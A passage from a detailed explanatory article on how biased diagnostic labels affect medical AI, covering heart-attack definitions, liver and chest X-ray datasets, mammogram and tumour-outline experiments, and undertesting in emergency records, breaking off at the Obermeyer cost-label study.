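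The definition of a heart attack can also bias the labels. CoDE-ACS was trained to identify classic heart attacks and those caused by blocked or narrowed stents, but not those caused by a tear in an artery, a spasm or a travelling clot. Nautilus' *New Heart Attack Definitions Could Lead to Better Care for Women* (2026) reports that these excluded causes disproportionately affect women. The 2026 definition puts them in the same "primary" category as classic heart attacks, so a woman with a torn artery could have been a negative example in CoDE-ACS's training data but would count as a primary heart attack today. As with the knee grading scale, doctors could apply the definition correctly and still leave more disease unlabelled in one group.

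The number of women affected is unknown. In High-STEACS, tears, spasms and travelling clots were part of a category that made up 16% of women's diagnoses and 12% of men's, but this category also included people whose hearts were short of oxygen because of anaemia or another illness. Updating the labels would require going back to the records, but many women never had the angiogram that could reveal a tear.

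### Liver disease in an Indian dataset

The cause of a sex gap is harder to identify when nobody knows how the labels were made. *ILPD (Indian Liver Patient Dataset)* (2012), a page in the University of California, Irvine's data repository, describes a widely used set of records from 441 men and 142 women in Andhra Pradesh. Of these 583 patients, 416 have liver disease. Models use age, sex and eight blood measurements to predict the diagnosis. The dataset's creators, Ramana and Venkateswarlu, describe the diagnoses as "labeled by the experts" but don't say who the experts were or whether they used scans, biopsies or the same blood tests.

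In *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, Straw and Wu (2022) rebuilt four types of model that other researchers had trained on these data. They trained and tested each type 100 times on different random splits of the patients. They then repeated the experiment with equal numbers of women and men, using software to generate extra records. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false negative rate was for women than for men.

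| Model | Original data | Equal numbers of women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

The false positive rate was 7 to 18 points higher for men on the original data. The models predicted disease more readily in men, so they caught more of the sick men but also wrongly flagged more of the healthy ones. For logistic regression, these two gaps partly cancel out, and it was only about 3 points less accurate for women if sick and healthy patients count equally.

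Straw and Wu report that figure as a gap in AUC, but in all four models the reported gap equals the average of the gaps in detecting sick patients and correctly identifying healthy ones. They evidently calculated AUC from the models' yes-or-no answers, so the gap can't be used to tell whether the models ranked women's risk poorly or just used too high a cut-off for them. If the cut-off was too high, lowering it for women might fix much of the problem.

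The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Each test set contained only about 28 women with liver disease, so one more missed case would raise the false negative rate by nearly 4 points. Repeating the split 100 times reduces the effect of an unlucky split but doesn't add any women to the dataset.

### Labels, blood tests or too few women

Straw and Wu did not test the labels, so it is unknown how much of the gap the labels caused. If the experts and the models missed liver disease in some of the same women, the true false negative rate for women would be even higher than the measured one.

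Straw and Wu cite research suggesting that liver injury changes women's blood test results less than men's. In the Indian data, two liver enzymes ranked higher among the predictors for women than for men, while albumin, a protein made by the liver, ranked higher for men. Such differences could cause a model to miss liver disease in more women even if every label were correct. But the women's rankings come from just 142 people and may partly reflect chance.

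The small number of women probably matters too. The gap that remained after balancing the data is only weak evidence against this, because the extra records were variations on those of the original women and contained little new information. Balancing also lowered the share of women with liver disease from 65% to 31%, and of men from 73% to 54%, which would tend to make a model predict even less disease in women.

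*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* suggests that who is in the training data affects how well a model predicts liver cancer. A model trained only on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women, and training on both sexes gave the best results. However, more data may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that training separately on each sex improved predictions of fatty liver disease for men, but predictions for women remained poor. The researchers suspect that the models lacked relevant information, such as reproductive history.

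*Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* found the same pattern of errors in heart disease models, which missed more disease in women and overpredicted it in men. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) discusses high false negative rates for women under the heading of representation, but error rates alone can't rule out biased labels as a cause.

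### Doctors' judgement and harm to patients

Whatever cut-off is used, doctors may interpret the same evidence differently in women and men. Bima's comparison can't detect this, because any such habit would affect both rounds of diagnosis. Lee and colleagues mention bias among doctors as one possible reason why women received fewer tests and treatments, but did not measure it in their trial. A direct test would give doctors records that differed only in the patient's stated sex and compare the diagnoses. For heart attacks, the test would also have to specify which troponin cut-off to use, or a doctor who correctly applied the lower female limit would look biased.

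There is only weak evidence that biased labels have harmed women through AI systems in actual use. Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS on patients whose treatment was already over, so it did not affect their care. *Acute coronary syndromes*, a review of the field, calls for thorough evaluation on independent data. Straw and Wu rebuilt liver models from published research, and their audit did not follow any patients whom a model had misdiagnosed.

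The evidence that women receive less care even when no AI is involved is much stronger. In High-STEACS, women with a classic heart attack received fewer angiograms and preventive drugs than men with the same diagnosis. Older age did not fully explain the gap, which also appeared among younger patients. A model trained on better labels might identify more of these women, but the trial suggests doctors would still treat them less often than men.

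## Chest and breast scans with labels made from reports and by software

Software labelled most of the hundreds of thousands of images in the largest public chest X-ray collections, using reports that radiologists had written during ordinary care. Nobody has reviewed all these images one by one to label them, as two doctors did with the records of patients with heart injury in the High-STEACS trial.

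### How a report becomes a label

The CheXpert labeller, a widely used program, searches a report for phrases that name any of 14 common findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. It applies rules to decide whether the radiologist confirmed the finding, ruled it out or was unsure. If no phrase matches, it labels the finding "not mentioned". Developers often reduce these four labels to yes or no before training.

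| Collection | Hospital | Images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | CheXpert labeller |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 224,316 | CheXpert labeller |
| PadChest | San Juan, Spain | 160,868 | Doctors for 27%, a neural network for the rest |
| ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health | 112,120 | A program called NegBio |

Label errors can come from the report or from the software. A radiologist who is asked about pneumonia may overlook a slightly enlarged heart or not bother to mention it. If unmentioned findings are labelled as absent, the heart is then labelled normal. The software can also misread what the radiologist wrote. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of a lymphoma patient with a fever. The radiologist concluded that nothing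 suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as showing both pneumonia and lung cancer. Most labelling programs also give one label to the whole examination, even if only one of its images shows the disease.

These errors are label bias only if they affect some groups more than others. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* suggests this could happen if a hospital that mainly serves one community has less experienced radiologists, or if the software handles reports in one language worse than in another.

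### Two radiologists check the labels

Rafferty and colleagues asked two radiologists to check 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
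| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All six | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The sample gave rare findings as much weight as common ones, so the results don't show that half of all the labels in these collections are false. In the researchers' larger selection from MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" made up 45% of the labels. Weighting the results by how common each label was in that selection raises the two radiologists' agreement to about 69% and 73%.

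The figures for lung cancer also understate the software's accuracy. The researchers changed the original label, "lung lesion", which covers more than cancer, to "lung cancer". The two radiologists also disagreed on one image in five, so some labels that one of them rejected may have been right.

Still, the software evidently misread many correct reports. When at least one radiologist disputed a label, the researchers checked the original report. It supported the radiologist's correction in 64 of 70 CheXpert cases and in most of the disputed MIMIC-CXR cases.

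The check provides less evidence about missed disease, because only 20 images from each collection carried the label "no finding". The radiologists saw something abnormal in three to five of them. Rafferty and colleagues did not break down the errors by patients' sex, age or race, so their results show that the labels are poor but not whether they are biased.

### More missed disease in under-served groups

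The best-known evidence of group differences comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021). They trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three together (707,626 images). They then measured how often the network answered "no finding" for patients whose labels recorded a disease. They called this the underdiagnosis rate, because a hospital using such a network to sort patients might make these people wait longer for a doctor.

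In MIMIC-CXR, the network missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, and it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 did not record race or insurance. In CheXpert, the network again missed disease most often in women and younger patients.

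ChestX-ray14 was the exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. The estimate for the oldest group was based on only 37 images. The hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

Groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the network had simply been less accurate for those groups, both kinds of error should have been more common. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the network was selectively marking under-served patients as healthy.

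The researchers suspect the labels contributed. Doctors already underdiagnose some diseases in women and Black patients, and nobody had checked whether the labelling software was equally accurate for every group. The researchers' own method could have added to the problem, because they counted a disease as absent whenever a report described it as uncertain. An X-ray with "possible pneumonia" and nothing else therefore became an example of "no finding". If radiologists hedge more often about young patients, for instance, the labels will be biased even when the software reads every report correctly.

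### Biased labels or different rates of disease

The same pattern can appear even when every label is correct, if disease is more common in one group. For example, 60 of 100 people in group A might be ill, compared with 40 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a fifth of ill people and a fifth of healthy people might have X-rays too unclear to interpret.

An unclear X-ray belongs to an ill person 60% of the time if it comes from group A, but only 40% if it comes from group B. A network that can distinguish the groups and always picks the more likely answer will call every unclear X-ray from A ill and every one from B healthy. It will miss 20% of the ill people in B and none in A. It will also wrongly call 20% of the healthy people in A ill, and none in B.

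Disease rates differed between groups in these collections, particularly by age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also report that when the network predicted "no finding", women were less likely than men to be ill, and younger people less likely than older ones, which they attribute to the lower rate of disease in those groups. The contrast between missed disease and false alarms therefore can't show whether the labels were at fault.

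Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that unequal rates of missed disease are a problem whatever the cause, because a patient whose pneumonia goes unnoticed is harmed either way. But the fix depends on the cause. If the labels are biased, they need correcting. If the cause is a difference in disease rates, the developer could set a different cut-off for each group. That would produce more false alarms in the groups it was meant to help, and the hospital would need to know each patient's group.

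A shortage of images of women probably doesn't explain the gap between women and men. Images of women made up 48% of MIMIC-CXR. In their own tests, Rafferty and colleagues found that a network trained on PadChest had an AUC of 0.913 for women and 0.958 for men, even though 53% of the patients they selected were women. Under-representation can't explain that difference, although they suggest it leads to weaker results.

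Label errors can cause such a gap. Ceccon and colleagues ran experiments on seven datasets, including ChestX-ray14, and concluded that biased labels are a more serious cause of unequal performance than under-representation. However, they treated ChestX-ray14's software-made labels as correct.

To settle the question for these collections, radiologists would have to relabel a few thousand images without seeing the original reports, including enough images from each group to compare error rates.

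### A model that learned without labels

If label errors were the only cause of bias, a model trained without labels should treat groups more equally. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which had learned to match MIMIC-CXR images with the text of their reports. CheXzero is a foundation model, so developers can use it for many tasks without retraining it for each one. To look for pneumonia, it checks whether an image fits the sentence "The patient has pneumonia" better than "The patient has no pneumonia".

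The researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert, using other radiologists' readings as the reference standard. For three findings, including fluid around the lungs, CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or more accurate. But the share of disease it missed varied more than the share the radiologists missed between women and men, between age groups, and between Black and white patients.

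The labelling software's mistakes can't have caused CheXzero's gaps, because neither its training nor the test used the software's labels. The radiologists' omissions are still a possible cause, since the model learned from their reports. Different rates of disease, which Yang and colleagues also found in MIMIC-CXR, could also be a cause.

CheXzero may also have used information the radiologists lacked. A simple classifier could identify Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray, with an AUC of 0.78. Three other radiologists who tried to identify patients' race from the same images did little better than chance.

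The size of the difference is uncertain. Yang and colleagues report p values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which 666 images can't support. They probably treated each of 1,000 resampled versions of the data as new evidence. The gaps also depend on the cut-off chosen for the model.

They also compared CheXzero with an equally accurate network trained on labels. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC-CXR, but the network trained on labels generally did better on the other four collections. Training without labels therefore does not reliably avoid bias.

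### How biased test labels hide bias

Developers usually test a model on labels made the same way as the training labels. Suppose a disease affects 100 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups. The labels record 90 of every 100 cases in the first group and 60 in the second, and a model learns to copy the labels exactly.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
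| Cases recorded in the labels | 90 | 60 |
| Cases the model finds | 90 | 60 |
| Share found, according to the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Share really found | 90% | 60% |

The model misses 40% of the disease in the second group, yet it scores as perfect and perfectly fair on the test. The developer might notice that 9% of the first group and 6% of the second have positive labels, but could easily mistake that gap for a real difference in health.

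A better model would score worse on this test, so a developer who used the test to choose between the two models would pick the one that misses more disease. Suppose the better model finds 90 cases in each group, including all 60 labelled cases in the second group. The test will count the other 30 as false alarms, so a third of the model's alarms in that group will appear to be wrong.

Biased test labels can make a model look fairer than it is, depending on whether the model has learned the same errors.

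### Mammograms with deliberately wrong labels

Developers also use labelled data to choose a model's cut-off, and biased labels can do a lot of damage at this stage. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* reports an experiment on about 192,000 mammograms, in which a network had to recognise dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour. The experiment grouped the mammograms by scanner maker, and the network could tell these groups apart perfectly.

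For one maker at a time, the researchers took 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories and relabelled their images as "not dense". They set the cut-off so that the network flagged as dense 10% of the images labelled "not dense" in a separate validation set, which had either correct labels or the same errors as the training data. The table shows the share of dense images that the network detected for the affected maker, judged by the original labels.

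| Maker with wrong labels | Share of all images | No wrong labels | Wrong in training only | Wrong in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 89% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| GE | 8% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |

Wrong labels explain most of the collapse for Hologic. After the relabelling, roughly a fifth of the Hologic images marked "not dense" were really dense, so a network that flagged 90% of dense images would also flag about 19% of the images marked "not dense", even if it never flagged an image that was truly not dense. To bring that figure down to 10%, the researchers had to raise the cut-off until the network detected only about half of the dense images.

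A correctly labelled validation set prevented nearly all of this damage, but it helped much less when the wrong labels affected GE or Fujifilm images. The network had learned to give dense images from the affected maker lower scores, but the cut-off depended mainly on Hologic's images and was too high for the smaller group. Correct validation labels therefore work well when the errors affect most of the data, but a small group may need its own cut-off or corrected training labels.

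In another version, the researchers put the wrong labels in a random third of the images, which the network could not distinguish from the rest. With errors in both training and validation, detection fell from about 91% to 83% for all patients, so a comparison between groups would have found nothing unusual.

The experiment assumed that the original density labels were right, and it did not compare patient groups. Its results would apply most directly to such groups where hospitals serving different communities use different scanners.

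### Breast tumours outlined by software

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied naturally occurring errors in labels made by software. They used MAMA-MIA, a public collection of MRI scans from 1,506 women with breast cancer. Each scan has two outlines of the tumour, one from expert radiologists and one from an automatic program.

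The usual measure of how well two outlines match is the Dice score,

Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines)/(area of one + area of the other),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For a three-dimensional scan, volume replaces area. The automatic program produced a good outline, with a Dice score above 0.8, only about 70% as often for women aged 40 or under as for women aged 55 or over. But age accounted for just 1% of the variation in its scores, so the quality of outlines varied greatly at every age.

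The researchers trained networks on equal numbers of women from three age groups. The table compares the youngest and oldest groups.

| Outlines used for training | Outlines used for testing | 40 or under | 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Expert | Software | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software | Expert | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Testing against the software's outlines made the gap look 40% larger than it was. This is the opposite of what happened in the invented example, because this network had learned from experts and did not share the software's errors. When the software outlined a young woman's tumour badly, the network's score fell because its own outline was better. The study doesn't report results for a network both trained and tested on software outlines, which is the combination most likely to hide bias.

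Training on the software's outlines widened the real gap between the age groups' scores by 66%, from 0.040 to 0.066. This matters because developers increasingly use one model's output to train the next. The researchers tested whether the age groups' scores differed, but not whether this increase was larger than chance would produce.

Even with expert outlines, the network did worse on younger women. Their tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, and younger women tend to have denser breasts. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap, which was 0.036. The researchers conclude that younger women's scans are harder to learn from for reasons beyond the number of difficult cases.

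Another of their experiments is weaker than they suggest. To test whether label quality caused the original gap, they replaced some expert outlines with the software's versions and reported no meaningful effect. But they did this only where the software's outline was already good, so there was little reason to expect a change. When they made the replacement for the oldest group, the gap rose to 0.057.

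### Finding biased labels without clean ones

Expert outlines are expensive, and most collections have none to check the labels against. In a later study, Parikh and colleagues tried to find biased outlines using only the suspect labels. They divided the images into five parts and had a network predict the outlines in each part after training on the other four, so it was never trained on the labels it was used to check. A pixel's label counts as a suspected error if the network predicts a different label with at least average confidence. That average is the mean probability the network assigns to the predicted label across all pixels that carry it.

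For each image, the method calculates

error rate = E/U and direction = (E₊ − E₋)/U.

E is the number of suspected errors, and U is the number of pixels inside either the labelled outline or the predicted one. E₊ is the number of pixels that seem to be wrongly included in the label, and E₋ is the number that seem to be wrongly left out. A negative direction means the labelled outlines are probably too tight. Comparing the averages for two groups shows which group's labels look worse, and in which way.

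The researchers first tried the method on photographs of faces, shrinking some of the outlines in women's pictures. The suspected error rate for women was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk, while the rate for men stayed near 3%. The method also correctly identified the shrunken outlines as too tight.

The signal weakened when the researchers altered every woman's outline, because the network had learned to treat tight outlines as normal for women. A method that uses labels to find errors in those same labels works best when many of them are still correct. When the researchers gave one group looser outlines in a set of cell images, the suspected error rate went from 10.1% to 9.9%, so the method missed the change.

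In skin lesion images, the suspected error rate before the researchers altered anything was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin. The higher rate for darker skin could mean that the labels were worse or that the lesions were harder for the network to outline.

The face experiment also shows that an ordinary fairness test can mislead. The researchers measured how much predicted outlines overlapped with labelled ones, and compared the results for men and women. With half of the women's outlines altered, the gap between men and women was 11.4 percentage points when measured against the altered labels and 5.5 against the originals. With three-quarters altered, the gap measured against the altered labels fell to 10.0 points, while the real gap, measured against the originals, rose to 17.0.

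To reduce this bias, Parikh and colleagues trained a network to learn each group's outlining style separately and then draw every outline in the style of the group with the more reliable labels. When all the women's outlines were wrong, this reduced the real gap from 21.0 points to 8.9. But someone has to judge which group has the better labels, and if every group's labels are biased, the network will reproduce that bias. The researchers have not tested the method on chest or breast scans. They recommend that experts verify a small set of labels where possible, which is also the safer course for a developer with a limited budget.

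### Labels compared with other causes

Reviews of medical AI tend to rank labels below patient selection as a source of bias. In *State of abdominal CT datasets*, Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) rated 22 public collections of abdominal scans for seven kinds of bias. They rated 16 as high-risk for racial bias and 15 for selection bias, which they define as a narrow range of patients without the disease. They report that labelling bias was the least frequent kind, at 5.3%.

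Their own table doesn't support that ranking. It rates five of the 22 collections (23%) high-risk for labelling and none high-risk for demographic or temporal bias. The 5.3% figure equals one collection in 19, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the review.

The ratings also measure something different from label bias as defined here. Danaei and colleagues assessed how carefully people had checked the labels, and gave a low-risk rating to collections with at least two human reviewers and full expert validation. A collection could get that rating even if its experts all missed the same things. The racial bias rating describes which patients are in the collection, so a high rating doesn't mean that a model performed badly for any of them. Experts drew or corrected most of the outlines in these collections, so labelling may be less of a problem there than in chest X-ray collections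 labelled from reports.

*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, counted the sources of bias that studies had described. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% and labelling for 19%. The count probably understates labelling bias, because researchers can easily spot a missing group in a table of patients but need a second, better set of labels to find biased ones.

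There is better evidence that models fail at new hospitals for reasons unrelated to labels. A network that Rafferty and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.879 on that collection and 0.501 on CheXpert, which is no better than guessing. The same program had labelled both collections, so different labelling software can't be responsible. Different patients may be part of the reason, but a fall to chance suggests a technical mismatch, such as a difference in how the hospitals processed their images. Another of their networks identified almost perfectly which collection an X-ray came from.

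An algorithm's accuracy can depend as much on equipment as on patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm that detected 87% of eye disease cases in its validation study but only 60–80% in public clinics in northern India. Part of the drop came from cameras that took poorer pictures, a problem that better labels for the original images would not have solved.

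### What regulators ask of labels

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must properly manage the steps that prepare the data, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues object that such rules leave developers to work out what counts as an adequate search.

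As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, so manufacturers need to check which date is now in force.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance asking manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to explain how they established the reference standard and to report performance for relevant groups of patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding. The two requests are linked, because results by sex or race mean little if the reference standard misses more disease in one group. A manufacturer whose model copied the labels in the invented example could truthfully report identical results for both groups.

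*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a review of devices authorised over about a decade, in which fewer than 30% had public information on the demographic make-up of their training data. That figure doesn't cover how well each device worked for different groups, but without the demographic information a hospital can't judge whether a device was trained on patients like its own.

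Outside researchers often can't fill the gap because public datasets lack the necessary information. Only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray collections reported patients' race or ethnicity, according to *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), a statement from the Radiological Society of North America. Broad racial categories can also hide differences between ethnic groups. In one example, the rate of missed disease often varied more between ethnic groups within one racial category, such as Korean and Indian patients recorded as "Asian", than between racial categories.

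## Emergency patients who were never tested

Some medical labels come from hospital records rather than annotators. To train a model that warns of serious infection, developers often use laboratory results. A common source is the blood culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from a patient's blood. Patients with a positive culture become positive examples, and all others become negative examples, including those whose doctors never ordered a culture. A doctor who decides not to test a patient therefore also labels that patient healthy, without intending to.

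Developers have practical reasons for labelling untested patients as negative. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) that reviewing every patient's chart can cost too much, and that a model trained only on tested patients may work only for the small fraction whom doctors test. Several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also rely on blood cultures, so a patient who hasn't had one can't count as having sepsis under those definitions.

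### Equal risk, unequal records

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups visit an emergency department, and 500 in each group (5%) have a serious infection. Doctors test 80% of the infected patients in group A and 70% of those in group B, and the test is always right. The records then show 400 infections in group A (4.0%) and 350 in group B (3.5%). A model that can tell the groups apart will learn that group B's risk is an eighth lower, although the risks are equal.

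Every laboratory result in this example is correct, but the labels have a false negative rate of 20% in one group and 30% in the other. Checking the model against the same records would not reveal the problem, just as biased test labels can hide bias in a model that reads X-rays.

If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, the gap can widen. Suppose they test an eighth fewer of group B's infected patients because the model rates the group's risk an eighth lower. The share tested falls from 70% to about 61%, and the infection rate in the next set of records is about 3.1%. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens warn of this feedback loop, though they did not observe it in a hospital.

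The correction divides by the share of infected patients who were tested, so 4.0/0.8 and 3.5/0.7 both become 5.0. But a hospital knows only what share of all its patients it tested, because the infected patients it missed appear healthy in its records.

### Testing gaps at two American hospitals

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how much testing differs between Black and white patients, using records of 336,824 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 541,310 to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. At each hospital they paired visits by patients of each race who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency from 1 to 5).

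The table shows the share of white patients' visits that included each test minus the share of Black patients' visits that did, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Test | Boston | Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
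| Troponin | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

These gaps are only one or two points. Before matching, the gap in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so most of that gap reflected differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency. The remaining gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the two hospitals had similar results.

The blood culture is the most important test for a model of infection. In Boston, 10.3% of white patients' matched visits included one, compared with 9.5% of Black patients'. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but because doctors seldom order the test, it means Black patients had about 8% fewer cultures. Suppose that one culture in ten finds an infection and that the missing cultures would have done so equally often. For every 10,000 matched visits in each group, the hospital would record 103 infections in white patients and 95 in Black patients. The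 skew would be smaller if doctors mainly skipped cultures that were unlikely to be positive. It would disappear if all the extra cultures in white patients were negative, because a healthy person gets the same label from a negative test as from no test.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues say that the gaps could reflect too little testing of one group or too much of the other, and their study can't distinguish between the two. For example, Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart-muscle injury. They may have had more conditions that justified it, such as high blood pressure or diabetes, since the researchers did not match patients on other illnesses.

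Matching can also hide unfair treatment. If nurses rate Black patients as less urgent than equally ill white patients, matching on the triage score pairs Black patients with healthier white ones. Repeating the analysis without the score gave similar results. But the main analysis matched only 51% of Black patients' visits at the Boston hospital and 69% at the Ann Arbor hospital, and both are teaching hospitals, so the gaps may differ elsewhere.

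Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues did not measure harm to a model. Doing so would require knowing which untested patients were ill. Their concern is still reasonable, because the Boston visits come from MIMIC-IV, one of the datasets that researchers use most often to train medical AI.

### When unequal testing skews a model

Unequal testing doesn't always cause a difference in a model's performance. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens call any difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and a difference in testing rates between patients at equal risk "undertesting". A hospital that tests older people more often because they are sicker shows disparate censorship, but not necessarily undertesting. Undertesting may also occur without disparate censorship if a hospital tests two groups equally often although one is sicker.

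Undertesting produces no performance gap between the groups if they have the same mix of characteristics and those characteristics predict illness equally well in both. In the invented example, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would estimate everyone's risk at 3.75%, which is equally too low for both groups. Leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee this result, because real records usually contain other clues to group membership.

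To study less tidy cases, the researchers simulated patients with ten characteristics each. A patient was ill if a risk score calculated from these characteristics reached 5. Simulated doctors tested everyone in one group who scored at least 5. For the other group, they raised the threshold in steps to 7, but also tested a few patients at random. The researchers trained models on the resulting labels and assessed the models against the true labels.

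The gap in AUC between the groups grew as the bar for testing rose when the undertested group was at higher risk, but stayed at or below 0.01 when that group was at lower risk, even if nearly all of its illness went unrecorded. The lower-risk group contained few ill patients, so missing them removed little of what the model needed to learn. This is only partly reassuring, because a model with a high AUC can still give ill patients scores too low to trigger an alert.

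Gaps also appeared when the same characteristics were related to illness differently in the two groups. For example, heart attacks may cause different symptoms in women and men. A testing rule that suits one group can miss very ill people in the other, and the model learns from those omissions. In the simulations, the gaps generally widened as the groups' patterns of illness diverged and as testing became less equal.

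The simulations show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how often it does. They assumed that a patient's characteristics perfectly separate the ill from the healthy, and that doctors mostly follow a fixed threshold. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold in practice.

### Estimating the missing results

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a correction that treats an untested patient's label as unknown and estimates it. The method first trains a model of illness on tested patients only. A second model estimates each patient's chance of being tested, using the patient's group and clinical information. The method then fills in each missing label with the first model's estimate, retrains that model on all patients, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

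Each round of training makes the following quantity as small as possible across all patients:

L(q, p) + q × L(y, p × t).

Here p is the model's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill, t is the estimated chance of a test, and y is the recorded label, which is 0 for anyone untested. The target q is the test result for a tested patient and the model's previous estimate for an untested one. L is a standard penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first term keeps p close to q. The second compares y with p × t, the chance that a patient is both ill and tested.

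For untested patients, the second term lowers the estimated risk of illness most where testing is common and doesn't change it where testing almost never happens. This is meant to offset the effect of ordinary training, which makes often-tested groups look riskier than rarely tested ones.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. The records must contain everything that affects both the patient's illness and the doctor's decision to test. If a doctor orders a culture because a patient looks grey and confused but doesn't record it, the correction will be wrong for untested patients. Group membership may affect testing, but it must not affect illness once the model accounts for the other information. Patients similar to the untested ones must also have some chance of being tested, so that the model has results to learn from.

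Chang and Wiens tested the correction on simulated patients, a quarter of whom had been tested. One group was twice as likely to be tested but half as likely to be ill. Training on the raw records gave a median AUC of 0.657, and the correction raised it to 0.787. Leaving out the untested patients raised it further, to 0.815, but in the worst case the difference in performance between the groups was larger than with the correction (0.083 against 0.060).

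The researchers also used real records of 5,301 Black and white patients, of whom about 90% had a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as true, then hid some of them to imitate biased testing decisions. The corrected model had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the diagnoses. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and white patients, but one of these had an AUC of 0.342, worse than guessing. The model trained on all the diagnoses had a larger gap than many of the others, so complete labels did not guarantee equal performance.

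*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related method for measuring fairness across a whole population when true labels exist only for the people a decision-maker accepted. The method predicts the missing labels, so the accuracy of its fairness measurements depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

### Health-care cost in place of illness

The best-known biased label in medicine, the cost of a patient's care, has no missing values. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of their care in the coming year. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care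 Risk Algorithm*, that cost efficiently summarises a person's needs, is available in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

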